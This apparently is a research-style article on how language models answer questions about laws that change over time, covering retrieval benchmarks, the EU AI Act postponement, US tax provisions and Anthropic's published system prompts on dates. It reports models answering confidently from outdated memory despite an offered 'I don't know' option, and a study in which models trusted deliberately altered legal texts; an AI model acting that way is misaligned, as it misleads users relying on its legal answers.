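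3. The model names the statute that probably applies, here the Civil Code.
4. In one variant, software finds the six passages of that statute closest in meaning to the question. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks the paragraphs it wants.
5. The model receives the full text of those paragraphs and writes its answer.

In general, if $d$ is the as-of date, the filter keeps a version only when

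$$s \le d < e$$

where $s$ is the day the version took effect and $e$ is the day its replacement did. The current version has no $e$ yet.

An ordinary search is poor at picking the version of a law that applies because it ranks texts by meaning, and two versions of a provision often differ by a single number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of France's standard corporate income tax rate, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, always in article 219 of the tax code. A search for "article 219 corporate tax rate" matches all five versions about equally well. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of their questions, accuracy fell substantially.

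### Results for German law

The table shows how often a grading model gave full marks for the conclusion:

| Model | Type of question | From memory | Web search | Date filter, search by meaning | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Change after cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Change after cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, one provision | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
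| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, one provision | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law, one provision | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, several provisions | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, several provisions | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law, several provisions | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

For changes after the cutoff, filtered statutes more than doubled the share of correct conclusions. The two ways of finding paragraphs worked about equally well for these changes, which suggests that having the right version matters more than the search method. But the right version isn't always enough. DeepSeek V3.2 improved much less than Claude Opus 4.5, and ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions involving several provisions when software searched by meaning, possibly because it hadn't received all the paragraphs it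 needed.

ChatGPT-5.1 answered every question from memory, although its prompt included a sentence to use when it lacked enough information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used that sentence for 22 of 115 questions. On the other 93, its conclusion was still right only about 30% of the time. ChatGPT-5.1 scored higher, but a tenant would be better off hearing "I don't know" than being confidently told last year's rule.

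The scores from memory also overstate what the models knew. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that consistently applied the superseded rule would get almost all of them wrong, because the experts had removed questions where both versions led to the same result. On the 115 questions about recent changes, neither model received full marks for legal reasoning on any answer from memory. The marking was strict, though, and with filtered statutes about half the answers received full marks for reasoning, and 70% to 75% for applying the right version. Some of the correct conclusions with filtered statutes were therefore lucky too.

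Prior and colleagues used a language model as the grader, gave it a reference answer, and had a legal expert independently mark 192 of the same responses. These checks matter because, as Cymbler and colleagues reasonably object, a language model may share the bias it is supposed to detect and accept an answer from the wrong year. The grader and the expert agreed closely on the conclusions, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether the responses cited the right provisions, with a kappa of 0.55, so those marks are less reliable.

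### A French test without a grading model

Cymbler and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only for numbers, which software can check. They gave eleven models 209 questions about past French tax rules. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. With a search that returned the versions in force on the relevant date, they answered 98.3% correctly.

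The two low figures result mostly from the test's design. The researchers had dropped every question that any model answered correctly in four attempts, and the current text doesn't contain the right number for all but one of the remaining questions. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that eleven quite different models, including small open ones, can use an old version once they have it. It is higher than the German scores probably because copying a number from a statute is easier than applying the statute to a dispute. Also, 84% of the questions named the article, which made the search easier.

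### Why web search did less well

Web search helped Claude a lot on the German questions, but barely helped ChatGPT-5.1. One possible reason is that search was optional for these models, and they may often have relied on memory. For DeepSeek, software always ran the search and pasted the results into the prompt, yet it gained only two or three percentage points.

Searching also worked better for more recent law. Prior and colleagues split the questions about older law at October 2014, halfway through the period the questions cover. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later events, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other settings, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers attribute the gap to search tools that favour recent pages, but there may also be fewer pages about the law of 2008 still online.

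Models also search without mentioning dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared search agents on Chinese legal questions, most of which mentioned a year. Existing agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries that included a date. A small model the researchers trained on questions from different legal periods wrote more than 500 such queries.

In one test case, a family disputes an inheritance from 2001 to 2004 involving a notarised will and an audio-recorded will. Under the law of the time, the recording could not override the notarised will. China's Civil Code changed that rule in 2021, and the agents without a date filter applied the Code and reached the wrong result. The trained model used a web search to find that the rule had changed, then got the exact wording of the old law from a database that lists start and end dates for every article.

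### The transition to China's Civil Code

China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021, replacing nine earlier statutes. It has 1,260 articles, according to China Daily's *Civil code compliant judicial interpretation on contracts takes effect* (2023). Courts have to apply both the old and new law for years afterwards, because people keep suing over events before 2021.

The Supreme People's Court issued rules for deciding between the old law and the Code. According to Conventus Law (2021), a legal news site, the law in force when the facts occurred generally applies, but if the facts continue past the Code's start date, the Code applies. The Code can also apply to earlier facts if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the matter.

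Transitional rules cover certain situations that span the change. Suppose two companies signed a supply contract in 2019 that is still running. The old Contract Law generally applies to a dispute over a delivery missed in 2020, but the Code applies to a dispute over one missed in 2022, because that dispute is about performance after the Code took effect. Software that filtered statutes by contract date would supply the wrong law for the 2022 delivery.

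Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models can make this choice. They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the Code. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. Each run used 100 cases of each kind, and the researchers repeated it four times with different samples. The score for a case is

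$$\frac{\text{provisions named in the right version}}{\text{provisions named by the court, the model or both}}$$

so a model loses points for naming irrelevant provisions as well as for missing relevant ones.

All nine models averaged above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, with 82% and 1.4%. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code where an older statute governed, rather than from naming an irrelevant law.

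### The models knew the rules

Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain these errors. Huang and colleagues showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or an earlier statute, and the models got 88% to 100% right. Another 16 questions covered the general and transitional rules, such as which law governs the 2022 delivery, and every model got more than 80% right. That set is small and each question had two options, but the contrast with scores below 25% is still large.

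The researchers then added hints to the prompt. A short reminder told the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively. A longer hint also summarised the general rule and its exceptions. These are average scores on old-law cases:

| Model | No hint | Short reminder | Reminder and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 8% | 44% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 9% | 39% | 44% |
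| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1% | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 29% | 26% | 16% |

For most of the reasoning models, the short reminder produced most of the gain, even though it doesn't specify which law to choose. So these models can often work out the right version but don't check it unless prompted. Similarly, in *Before You Continue*, models could calculate elapsed time but didn't detect that it broke a rule. In four open models, the hints also made predictions of words about legal versions less certain. Huang and colleagues think the models may have been reconsidering a choice they would otherwise have made automatically.

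However, the researchers tried the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that made models favour older statutes regardless of the dates would also raise these scores, and the longer one includes an instruction to consider whether the timing requires the old law. Giving the same hints with cases under the Code would be an easy way to check. Until someone does this, developers shouldn't assume that the reminder improves accuracy overall.

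Newer models do better, but they still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. Without hints, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases and 68% on new-law cases at medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32% on old-law cases, depending on its effort setting, and around 70% on the others. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score was 41% at low effort and 33% at maximum effort.

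### Models don't always prefer newer law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Indian contract law. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI scored 80% to 100% on cases about long-established doctrines such as offer and acceptance. On ten cases about the 2018 amendments to remedies and related newer case law, they scored 70%, 60% and 50%. The amendments were already years old, so the training cutoff probably doesn't explain the lower scores. But with ten cases, the difference is only a few answers, and those cases may have been harder.

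Models may favour whichever version of a law their training text covers most, which would explain both patterns. China's Civil Code was a major national event and drew a great deal of commentary, which a modest amendment may not have done. Fan and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. A developer therefore can't correct the problem with a general instruction to prefer older or newer law.

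### Recalling a version by its date

In the Civil Code study, models must choose a version from the facts of a case. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler skills on Chinese law. In one task, models give the date a particular version took effect, which for the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law is August 27, 2009. In another, they identify the version in force on a given day, such as March 2, 1998, and in a third they answer yes or no to whether a version was in force. Other tasks concern the dates in a case, such as how many days passed between two events.

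The table shows accuracy with reasoning turned on:

| Model | When did this version start? | Which version was in force? | Was this version in force? | Days between two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 59% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 61% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% | 58% | 91% | 98% |
| LegalOne-8B | 74% | 47% | 87% | 81% |

The three larger models almost never miscount the days, but they name the right version of a law only about 60% of the time. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the yes-or-no questions from 67% to 91%, because the model could compare the dates before answering, but its score on naming the version barely changed, going from 60% to 59%.

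In 85% of the wrong answers about versions, the model named the right law but gave the wrong version label. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a model trained on legal text, mostly invented one for a law that had none. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 invented labels more often and LegalOne-8B omitted them more often. Under the test's rules, a law without a label is the original version, so when a model wrongly omits the label, someone who looks up that text could find a rule that has changed several times since.

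Deadlines were also difficult. On the benchmark's questions about whether a legal right had expired, GPT-5.4 with reasoning was right 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 74%. To answer these questions, a model has to determine how long the period is, which event starts it and whether anything interrupts it, as well as count the days.

### When the dated source is wrong or incomplete

Filtering relies on the dates in the database instead of the model's memory, and those dates can be wrong. In the Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022), a Chinese-German edition of the rules on the Civil Code's effect in time, the Chinese text says that the rules apply from January 1, 2021, but the German translation says January 1, 2016. A database built from the German column would treat the rules as in force five years too early, before the Code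 existed.

A model probably wouldn't catch such an error. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models EU legal texts with misleading alterations, including changed effective dates. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed wrong, but they tended to trust the altered texts even when these conflicted with what they knew. Larger models were more prone to this. The experiment mixed changed dates with other alterations, such as changes to a law's scope, so it doesn't show how often a wrong date alone misleads a model.

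A new rule can take effect on different dates for different contracts. The German reform that let tenants object by email also relaxed the formal requirements for long commercial leases, as the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) notes. But for commercial leases signed before the reform, the new rule applies in full only from January 2, 2026, according to Arnold (2024), in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*. A filter that uses only the date January 1, 2025 would apply the new rule in full to an old shop lease a year too soon. The database also needs the transitional provision, and someone has to update the database when legislators move a start date.

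Court rulings can also change what a provision means without changing its text, so a filter that tracks only the text of statutes would miss them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal databases should record these rulings as dated events, with the people and places they affect, and that software should flag them for a lawyer when their effect is unclear.

Questions in the German test state their dates in a form that software can find by pattern matching, whereas real users often give no date or write "last winter". Software may also have to choose between dates. The tenant's question contains two, but both are in February 2025, so either leads to the right version. If the notice had arrived on December 20, 2024 and the tenant had emailed an objection on January 5, 2025, the email would be valid, because the date of the objection determines the form it needs. Software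 that picked the date of the notice would retrieve the old rule, and the model would then give a wrong answer supported by an official text.

### What today's date can settle

Today's date matters when it is the as-of date, or when the assistant needs it to work out the as-of date. It doesn't supply the text of any law:

| Question | What today's date contributes | What the assistant needs from a dated source |
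|---|---|---|
| Can I object to my notice by email? | The as-of date | The rule in force today |
| I emailed my objection in December. Was it valid? | The year of that December | The rule in force that month |
| Could the police order this blood sample on March 3, 2017? | Nothing | The rule before August 24, 2017 |
| Which law covers a delivery missed in 2022 under a 2019 contract? | Nothing | The old law, the Code and the transitional rules |

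In the second row, the applicable rule depends on the current date. If the tenant asks in January 2025, the objection dates from December 2024 and needed a signature. If the tenant asks in January 2026, it dates from December 2025 and the email was enough. A model whose assumed date is a year behind would therefore retrieve the wrong rule, even if the database were perfect.

For the last two rows, knowing the current date more accurately wouldn't help. The assistant should first identify the event that the legal question depends on, then find the version of the law that applies to that event. If it can see only the current statute, it should tell the user so. For the blood sample, it would say that the police may order one under current law, but that the event was in 2017 and the answer could have been different under the law at that time.

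## The EU AI Act: when a law's own start dates are moved

The German and Chinese tests used laws whose start dates were already settled. Lawmakers can also move a start date before it arrives, as the EU did in 2026 with its AI Act. The postponement took effect on July 27, six days before many of the duties on high-risk systems were due to begin. A model trained on the original schedule and given today's date will wrongly treat those duties as already applicable.

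### The schedule adopted in 2024

The AI Act applies in stages, but the text that lawmakers approved had no calendar dates for them. The May 2024 version of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has blanks instead, with notes such as "24 months from the date of entry into force". According to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from the German workplace-safety body KAN, the EU published the act on July 12, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1. The general start date became August 2, 2026. A model with only the May text would have to find the publication date and count forward, and counting 24 months from August 1, 2024 gives August 1, 2026, which is one day too early.

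An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the act lists the uses, which include recruitment and exam scoring. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Companies that make high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, among other things. Under the 2024 schedule, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for the products.

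### From proposal to law

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changing those dates. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives the reasons: countries were late in naming the authorities to supervise the rules, and the technical standards showing companies how to comply weren't ready.

The proposal didn't simply replace one date with another. As the law firm CMS explains, the duties for Annex III uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a fixed final date if that came first. If $D$ is the day of the Commission's decision, then

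$$\text{start date} = \min(D + 6\text{ months},\ \text{December 2, 2027})$$

For products, the wait was 12 months and the final date was August 2, 2028. Nobody could have calculated the start date from this text alone, because $D$ depended on a decision the Commission hadn't made.

Until the proposal became law, August 2, 2026 remained the legal start date. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), by another law firm, William Fry, made this point and recommended that companies keep preparing because it wasn't clear that the proposal would pass.

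It did pass, with changes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, drops the Commission decision and makes the two final dates the start dates. Parliament voted for it on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on June 29. The EU published it on July 24, and it entered into force three days later. (A timeline from the Parliament's own research service, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), gives May 29 as the adoption date, which conflicts with the official text.)

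The law postponed only some of the rules and added a new ban:

| Rule | Start date in the 2024 act | Start date now | In effect on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Same | Yes |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Same | Yes |
| Most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Same | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Yes, for three days |
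| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | Yes, for three days |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | No |

A model that remembers only that "the EU delayed the AI Act" could therefore make the opposite mistake and tell a company that nothing applies yet.

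### One question, three answers

Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs for European employers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives such software as an example of a high-risk use. On December 5, 2026, the company asks an assistant whether the high-risk duties apply to it today. The correct answer is no, because the duties do not apply to it until December 2, 2027.

Suppose three models without web search are given the question and the correct date. Their answers here are worked out from the legal texts, not taken from tests.

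| What the model knows | Likely answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 schedule | Yes, since August 2, 2026 | The duties haven't started |
| The schedule and the proposal | Either "yes, since August" or "not until the Commission decides" | The first ignores the proposal, and the second treats it as law |
| The final law | No, they start on December 2, 2027 | Nothing |

Claude Haiku 4.5 could be the first model, since its training data ends in July 2025. Its arithmetic would be correct, because December 5 comes after August 2, but having the correct date would make its answer worse. If it assumed it was still 2025, it would happen to be right that the duties hadn't started, though it would still give the wrong start date. Developers who add the date to a prompt fix many errors, but they can also lead a model that relies on an old schedule to make a confident false statement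 about the present.

GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of April 30, 2026, could be the second. Its training data can't show whether the proposal passed, so its answer should be explicitly conditional on that. If it treats the proposal as law, its "no" is still correct, but it wrongly advises the company to watch for a Commission decision that the final law doesn't require. It could also get other duties wrong. The proposal would have moved the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to the Commission and national governments, but the final law keeps a softer version of that duty on companies, so the CV company must still take measures to help its staff understand AI.

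The third model is harder to find. Even Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has training data only up to June, which might include the vote in Parliament but not the law's publication in July. In practice, an assistant would need to search for the final law or get its text from the company.

Whether the high-risk duties apply also depends on when a system was first sold. They generally don't cover a system that was already on the market when they began, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. When the start date moved, so did this cutoff. If the company first sold its software in October 2026, it missed the original cutoff by two months but met the new one by more than a year. So even in 2028, an assistant would have to ask when the first copy went on sale and whether the design has changed significantly since. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption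 ends on August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### US tax cuts that were due to expire

Lawmakers can also cancel an end date. In December 2017, the US Congress cut income tax rates for individuals, but only through 2025. Without a new law, the earlier rates, most of them higher, would have returned on January 1, 2026. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, which made most of the expiring provisions permanent. Congress made the tax rates permanent largely by deleting the words "and before January 1, 2026" from the tax code.

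A model that knows only the 2017 law would get the 2026 tax year wrong:

| Question about 2026, for a single person | Answer from the old schedule | Actual law |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate on the last dollar of $40,000 in taxable income | 15% | 12% |
| Highest tax rate | 39.6% | 37% |
| Standard deduction, the amount most people subtract from income before tax | About half the actual amount | $16,100 |

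In December 2026, such a model might answer, "The 2017 tax cuts expired at the end of last year, so your rate has gone up to 15%." Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily make this mistake because its training data ends in the month Congress cancelled the expiry.

Congress also didn't extend everything unchanged. The 2017 law limited the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000 through 2025. The new law raised the limit to $40,000 for 2025, with small yearly increases and a return to $10,000 in 2030. A model that predicted the limit would either expire or stay the same would have been wrong.

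A wrong forecast can also do damage before the scheduled date. In spring 2025, an assistant could correctly say that the law provided for higher tax rates in 2026. If it said that rates *would* rise, a user might have moved income from 2026 to 2025 to avoid the increase, and would then have paid the tax a year early without getting a lower rate.

### Treating a schedule as a forecast

When a model's training data ends before a scheduled change, the data covers what lawmakers planned but not what happened, so the model has to predict whether they kept to the plan. They often do. The AI Act's bans started on time in February 2025, as did its rules for general-purpose models that August. An assistant shouldn't assume that every future date in a law is as likely to move as to hold.

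A model's training data may include reasons to doubt some dates more than others. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, and they missed that deadline and a later one in August. Training data through mid-2025 could have included the first missed deadline, which was a reason to doubt the August 2026 start date. In the tax case, the reason for doubt was that letting the cuts expire would raise taxes for most households, which few politicians want to defend.

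The new dates may change too. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards and were still developing the rest. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". If the standards are late again, lawmakers may well postpone the duties again. A model that learns the December 2027 date now and is still in use in January 2028 will have the same problem Claude Haiku 4.5 has today.

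The assistant can avoid the false statement that the duties started on August 2, 2026 by saying that they "were due to start" on that date, which is true whether or not the EU postponed them. This wording also shows the user that the start date is what to check.

Old schedules stay online, so the choice of source matters. *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a page from the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, gives August 2, 2026 as the date the act applies. That is still the general start date, but a company with a high-risk system would wrongly conclude that its duties start then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is more misleading because it exists in two versions with the same title and no publication date. The older version has the high-risk duties for Annex III uses starting in August 2026, and the newer one has them starting in December 2027.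 A search for "Digital Omnibus on AI" can also turn up the wrong text, since the proposal and the final law share that name.

The safest source is the current consolidated text of the act, which includes later amendments and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website. The original 2024 text is official, but it still has the old dates. For US taxes, the safest source is the tax agency's figures for the year in question.

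If the first model can't search, it could answer the CV company like this:

> Under the schedule I know, which is from mid-2025, the high-risk duties for recruitment software were due to start on August 2, 2026. That date has passed, but I don't know whether the EU postponed the duties before then. I suggest checking Article 113 in the current consolidated version of the AI Act on EUR-Lex before you rely on this date. Other parts of the act have their own start dates, and some may already apply to you, so I'd check those too.

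The company can act on this answer even though the model has no information about the postponement. It will find the December 2027 date in Article 113, and the answer's last sentence should lead it to the AI literacy duty, which already applies. If the assistant can search, it should read Article 113 itself and begin its answer with "no".

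## What Anthropic's published instructions tell Claude about dates

The suggested answer for the CV company gave the schedule the model knew, how old that knowledge was, and where to find the current schedule. Anthropic asks Claude for much the same in the system prompts it publishes for its apps. Those prompts also contain date-dependent facts and rules, a few of which were outdated by autumn 2026.

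Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has the copyright rule on works published before 1929 and a long paragraph about the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer version, whose prompt may differ. The newer prompt probably still has the cutoff paragraph, because three older Opus models had nearly the same paragraph in their prompts on November 9, after Fable 5.2 came out. None of those three prompts had the copyright rule, so it is harder to guess whether Fable 5.2's prompt has it.

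### The cutoff paragraph

The Fable 5.1 prompt gives the end of June 2026 as the date past which Claude can't answer reliably. It tells Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" if that person were talking to someone from today, and software fills in today's date. More specific instructions follow:

- For current news, such as who holds an office, Claude gives its latest information, adds that it may be outdated, and suggests web search.
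- Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without search.
- Wherever newer developments could have superseded its knowledge, Claude says so.
- Claude mentions its cutoff only when it is relevant.

The comparison with a person from June should make Claude less likely to disbelieve the date it is given. Someone from June 2026 who meets a visitor from December would expect to hear about unfamiliar events and would have no reason to call them fake, the way Gemini 3 did.

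But a model could follow only the first half of the comparison and answer as if it were still June. In December, it would then give the wrong age for the user born in September 2008.

Anthropic used to state the date more plainly. *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (Anthropic, 2025), an Italian page with the prompt in English, has "The current date is" on its second line and repeats the date in the cutoff paragraph. The Fable 5.1 prompt gives the date only once, inside the comparison. Willison (2026) noticed this in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* and suggested that the late position makes sense for caching. Providers save money by processing the opening of a prompt once and reusing the result in other chats that begin the same way. If the date were near the top, they would have to reprocess everything after it whenever the date changed.

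The saving could have a downside if models give less weight to a date mentioned in passing. Anthropic publishes no figures on this, but it would be worth measuring, because moving and rewording a date changed many answers in the Vietnamese tests. The slot for the date shows that the apps still supply one in some chats, although Anthropic's overview page no longer mentions it.

### Neither confirm nor deny

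The instruction about later claims applies when, for example, a user tells Claude that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. Claude shouldn't say the user is wrong or accept the claim as fact, but it can explain what a postponement would mean for the company and which article of the act would show the new date.

Given today's date, Claude can work out some later facts without searching, such as that the user born in September 2008 has turned 18 or that a 30-day return period has ended. The instruction allows these inferences because it covers only claims that Claude can't verify. A model that treated every event after June 2026 as unknowable would be needlessly evasive.

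The line about superseded knowledge matters most for time-dependent rules, and it is fairly recent. In the prompts for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked for a warning only about news and events. In the February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6, it added a warning for any answer that later developments might have made outdated. Read literally, this covers almost every law. But Anthropic also asks for brief disclaimers in the Fable 5.1 prompt, so Claude has to judge how likely a law is to have changed. For example, it can reasonably give the age of majority in most places without a warning, but not a tax threshold.

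The paragraph's only example is about officeholders. An example about a law would probably help more, because a model can be careful about news and still give an old rule without a warning, as Llama 3.1 70B did.

Another instruction for Fable 5.1 may help. When Claude states a specific figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say that it can't verify it. The June prompt for Fable 5, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), doesn't include this instruction. An age limit is a specific figure, so the instruction applies even when a question doesn't look like news. Claude must also tell people who ask legal questions that it isn't a lawyer, but that disclaimer doesn't help the parent in Alabama, who needs to know that the age of consent may have changed.

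Anthropic has a stricter rule for one subject, over-the-counter medicines for children, which it added to the Opus 5 prompt between July and the end of October 2026. Claude must take the dose from the product's label, and if it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic says this is because small errors can seriously harm infants and toddlers. Although the rule doesn't mention dates, it also prevents Claude from giving a dose that the manufacturer has since changed.

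### Who receives the instructions

For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used in chats with search turned on. That explains why the published paragraph keeps telling Claude to suggest web search rather than use it.

Other parts of the prompt are also unpublished. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, the model replied that its prompt also contained blocks for whichever features were on. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this account fits what Anthropic says about the other versions. Some of those blocks may well deal with dates.

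Because the prompts don't apply to the API, a developer who uses Fable 5.1 to build an advice service for tenants gets the model without the date, the cutoff month or the request for warnings. Training may have taught the model some of the same behavior, but the developer can't count on that and should supply all three.

Users of the apps can switch models in the middle of a chat. If Opus 4.6 mentions that its knowledge ends in May 2025 and the user then switches to Fable 5.1, that message stays in the conversation, and the new model could mistake the cutoff for its own. It might then leave out a year of changes in the law, as GPT-5.4 seemed to do with its wrong cutoff. The Fable 5.1 prompt therefore explains that earlier messages with a different cutoff may be accurate because another model wrote them.

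### The sentence about the president

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) include a short block stating that Donald Trump is the current president of the United States and took office on January 20, 2025. Opus 4.6 has reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, even though the block looks like it was added to cover an event after the model's knowledge cutoff.

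Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's training cutoff and its training data about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The training text would include years of articles correcting that claim, but only a few months of articles reporting that he won in 2024. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the 2024 election.

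The sentence came and went:

| Prompt | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Names the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | January 2025 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | May 2025 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | May 2026 | No |

Willison connects the sentence's removal in Opus 4.7 with the model's later cutoff, which gave it a full year of text about the new presidency. That is plausible, but the cutoff can't be the only factor, because Opus 4.6 had the sentence and Opus 4.5 didn't, though both have the same cutoff. Perhaps the two models behaved differently, or Anthropic may have seen Opus 4.5 get the answer wrong and put the sentence back.

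The Opus 4.6 prompt corrects an even older fact. It tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the one run by NEDA, another US charity, because NEDA's helpline has permanently closed. It closed in 2023, so Claude's training data very likely includes reports of the closure, but it also includes many years of pages that recommend the helpline. As with the president, the problem is the amount of older text, not a missing fact.

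On November 9, 2026, the sentence about the president was still in the Opus 4.6 prompt, and still true. It gives no end date, but it will become false on January 20, 2029, when the term ends, or sooner if Trump leaves office early. The risk is small, since Anthropic will probably have retired Opus 4.6 by then and can edit the prompt at any time. The risk is greater for a developer who copies the sentence into an app and forgets about it.

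A different sentence did go out of date within months. In the August 2025 prompt for Opus 4.1, Anthropic listed its products and then wrote, "There are no other Anthropic products." By November, it had added beta versions of Claude for Chrome and Claude for Excel to the list in the Opus 4.5 prompt, but kept the same sentence after it. In the February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the sentence with a warning that details may have changed since the prompt was last edited, which stays true even if the company launches more products.

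### The notice about export controls

Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, so it had to be told that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. The first Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24 and reproduced in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), contains a notice that the models were released on June 9 and suspended on June 12, that the controls ended on June 30, and that access was restored on July 1.

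The notice tells Claude that it knows about these events only from the notice. If someone asks, Claude should confirm them, including the suspension. The notice adds that "Things may have developed since", so Claude should search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's site. Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

This is an exception to the rule about neither confirming nor denying later events, and a sensible one, because Anthropic has done the verifying. The notice is also better written than the sentence about the president:

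| | Sentence about the president | Notice about export controls |
|---|---|---|
| When the events happened | Before the model's cutoff | After the model's cutoff |
| Tells Claude why they may be unfamiliar | No | Yes |
| Warns that things may have changed | No | Yes |
| Gives the date of writing | No | No |

The last row is a small flaw. Claude can tell that Anthropic wrote the notice on or after July 1, the latest date in it. If a user asks on December 5, the notice could be up to five months old.

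Among the models whose prompts are compared here, only Opus 5 has the notice. Opus 4.7's November prompt, shown in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), doesn't include it, and the model's knowledge ends in January 2026. If a user asks both models about the suspension without search, Opus 5 should confirm it and Opus 4.7 should say it can't tell.

Fable 5.1's training text runs to the end of June, so it may include over two weeks of news about the suspension, but not the return of access on July 1. Its published prompt mentions neither event. The model could easily say no if asked whether people can use Fable 5. The general instruction about superseded knowledge would prevent this mistake only if the model considers that the suspension may have ended.

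Another passage in the Opus 5 prompt is out of date. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, Opus 5 sometimes answers in its place, and in the July prompt Anthropic warned that users might find this confusing because "it's very recent!" Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the company had edited the passage at least twice by November 9, to add Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, but had kept "very recent" even though the passage was by then more than 15 weeks old. Whoever made the edits was probably looking for model names, and it is easy to overlook that "recent" also goes out of date.

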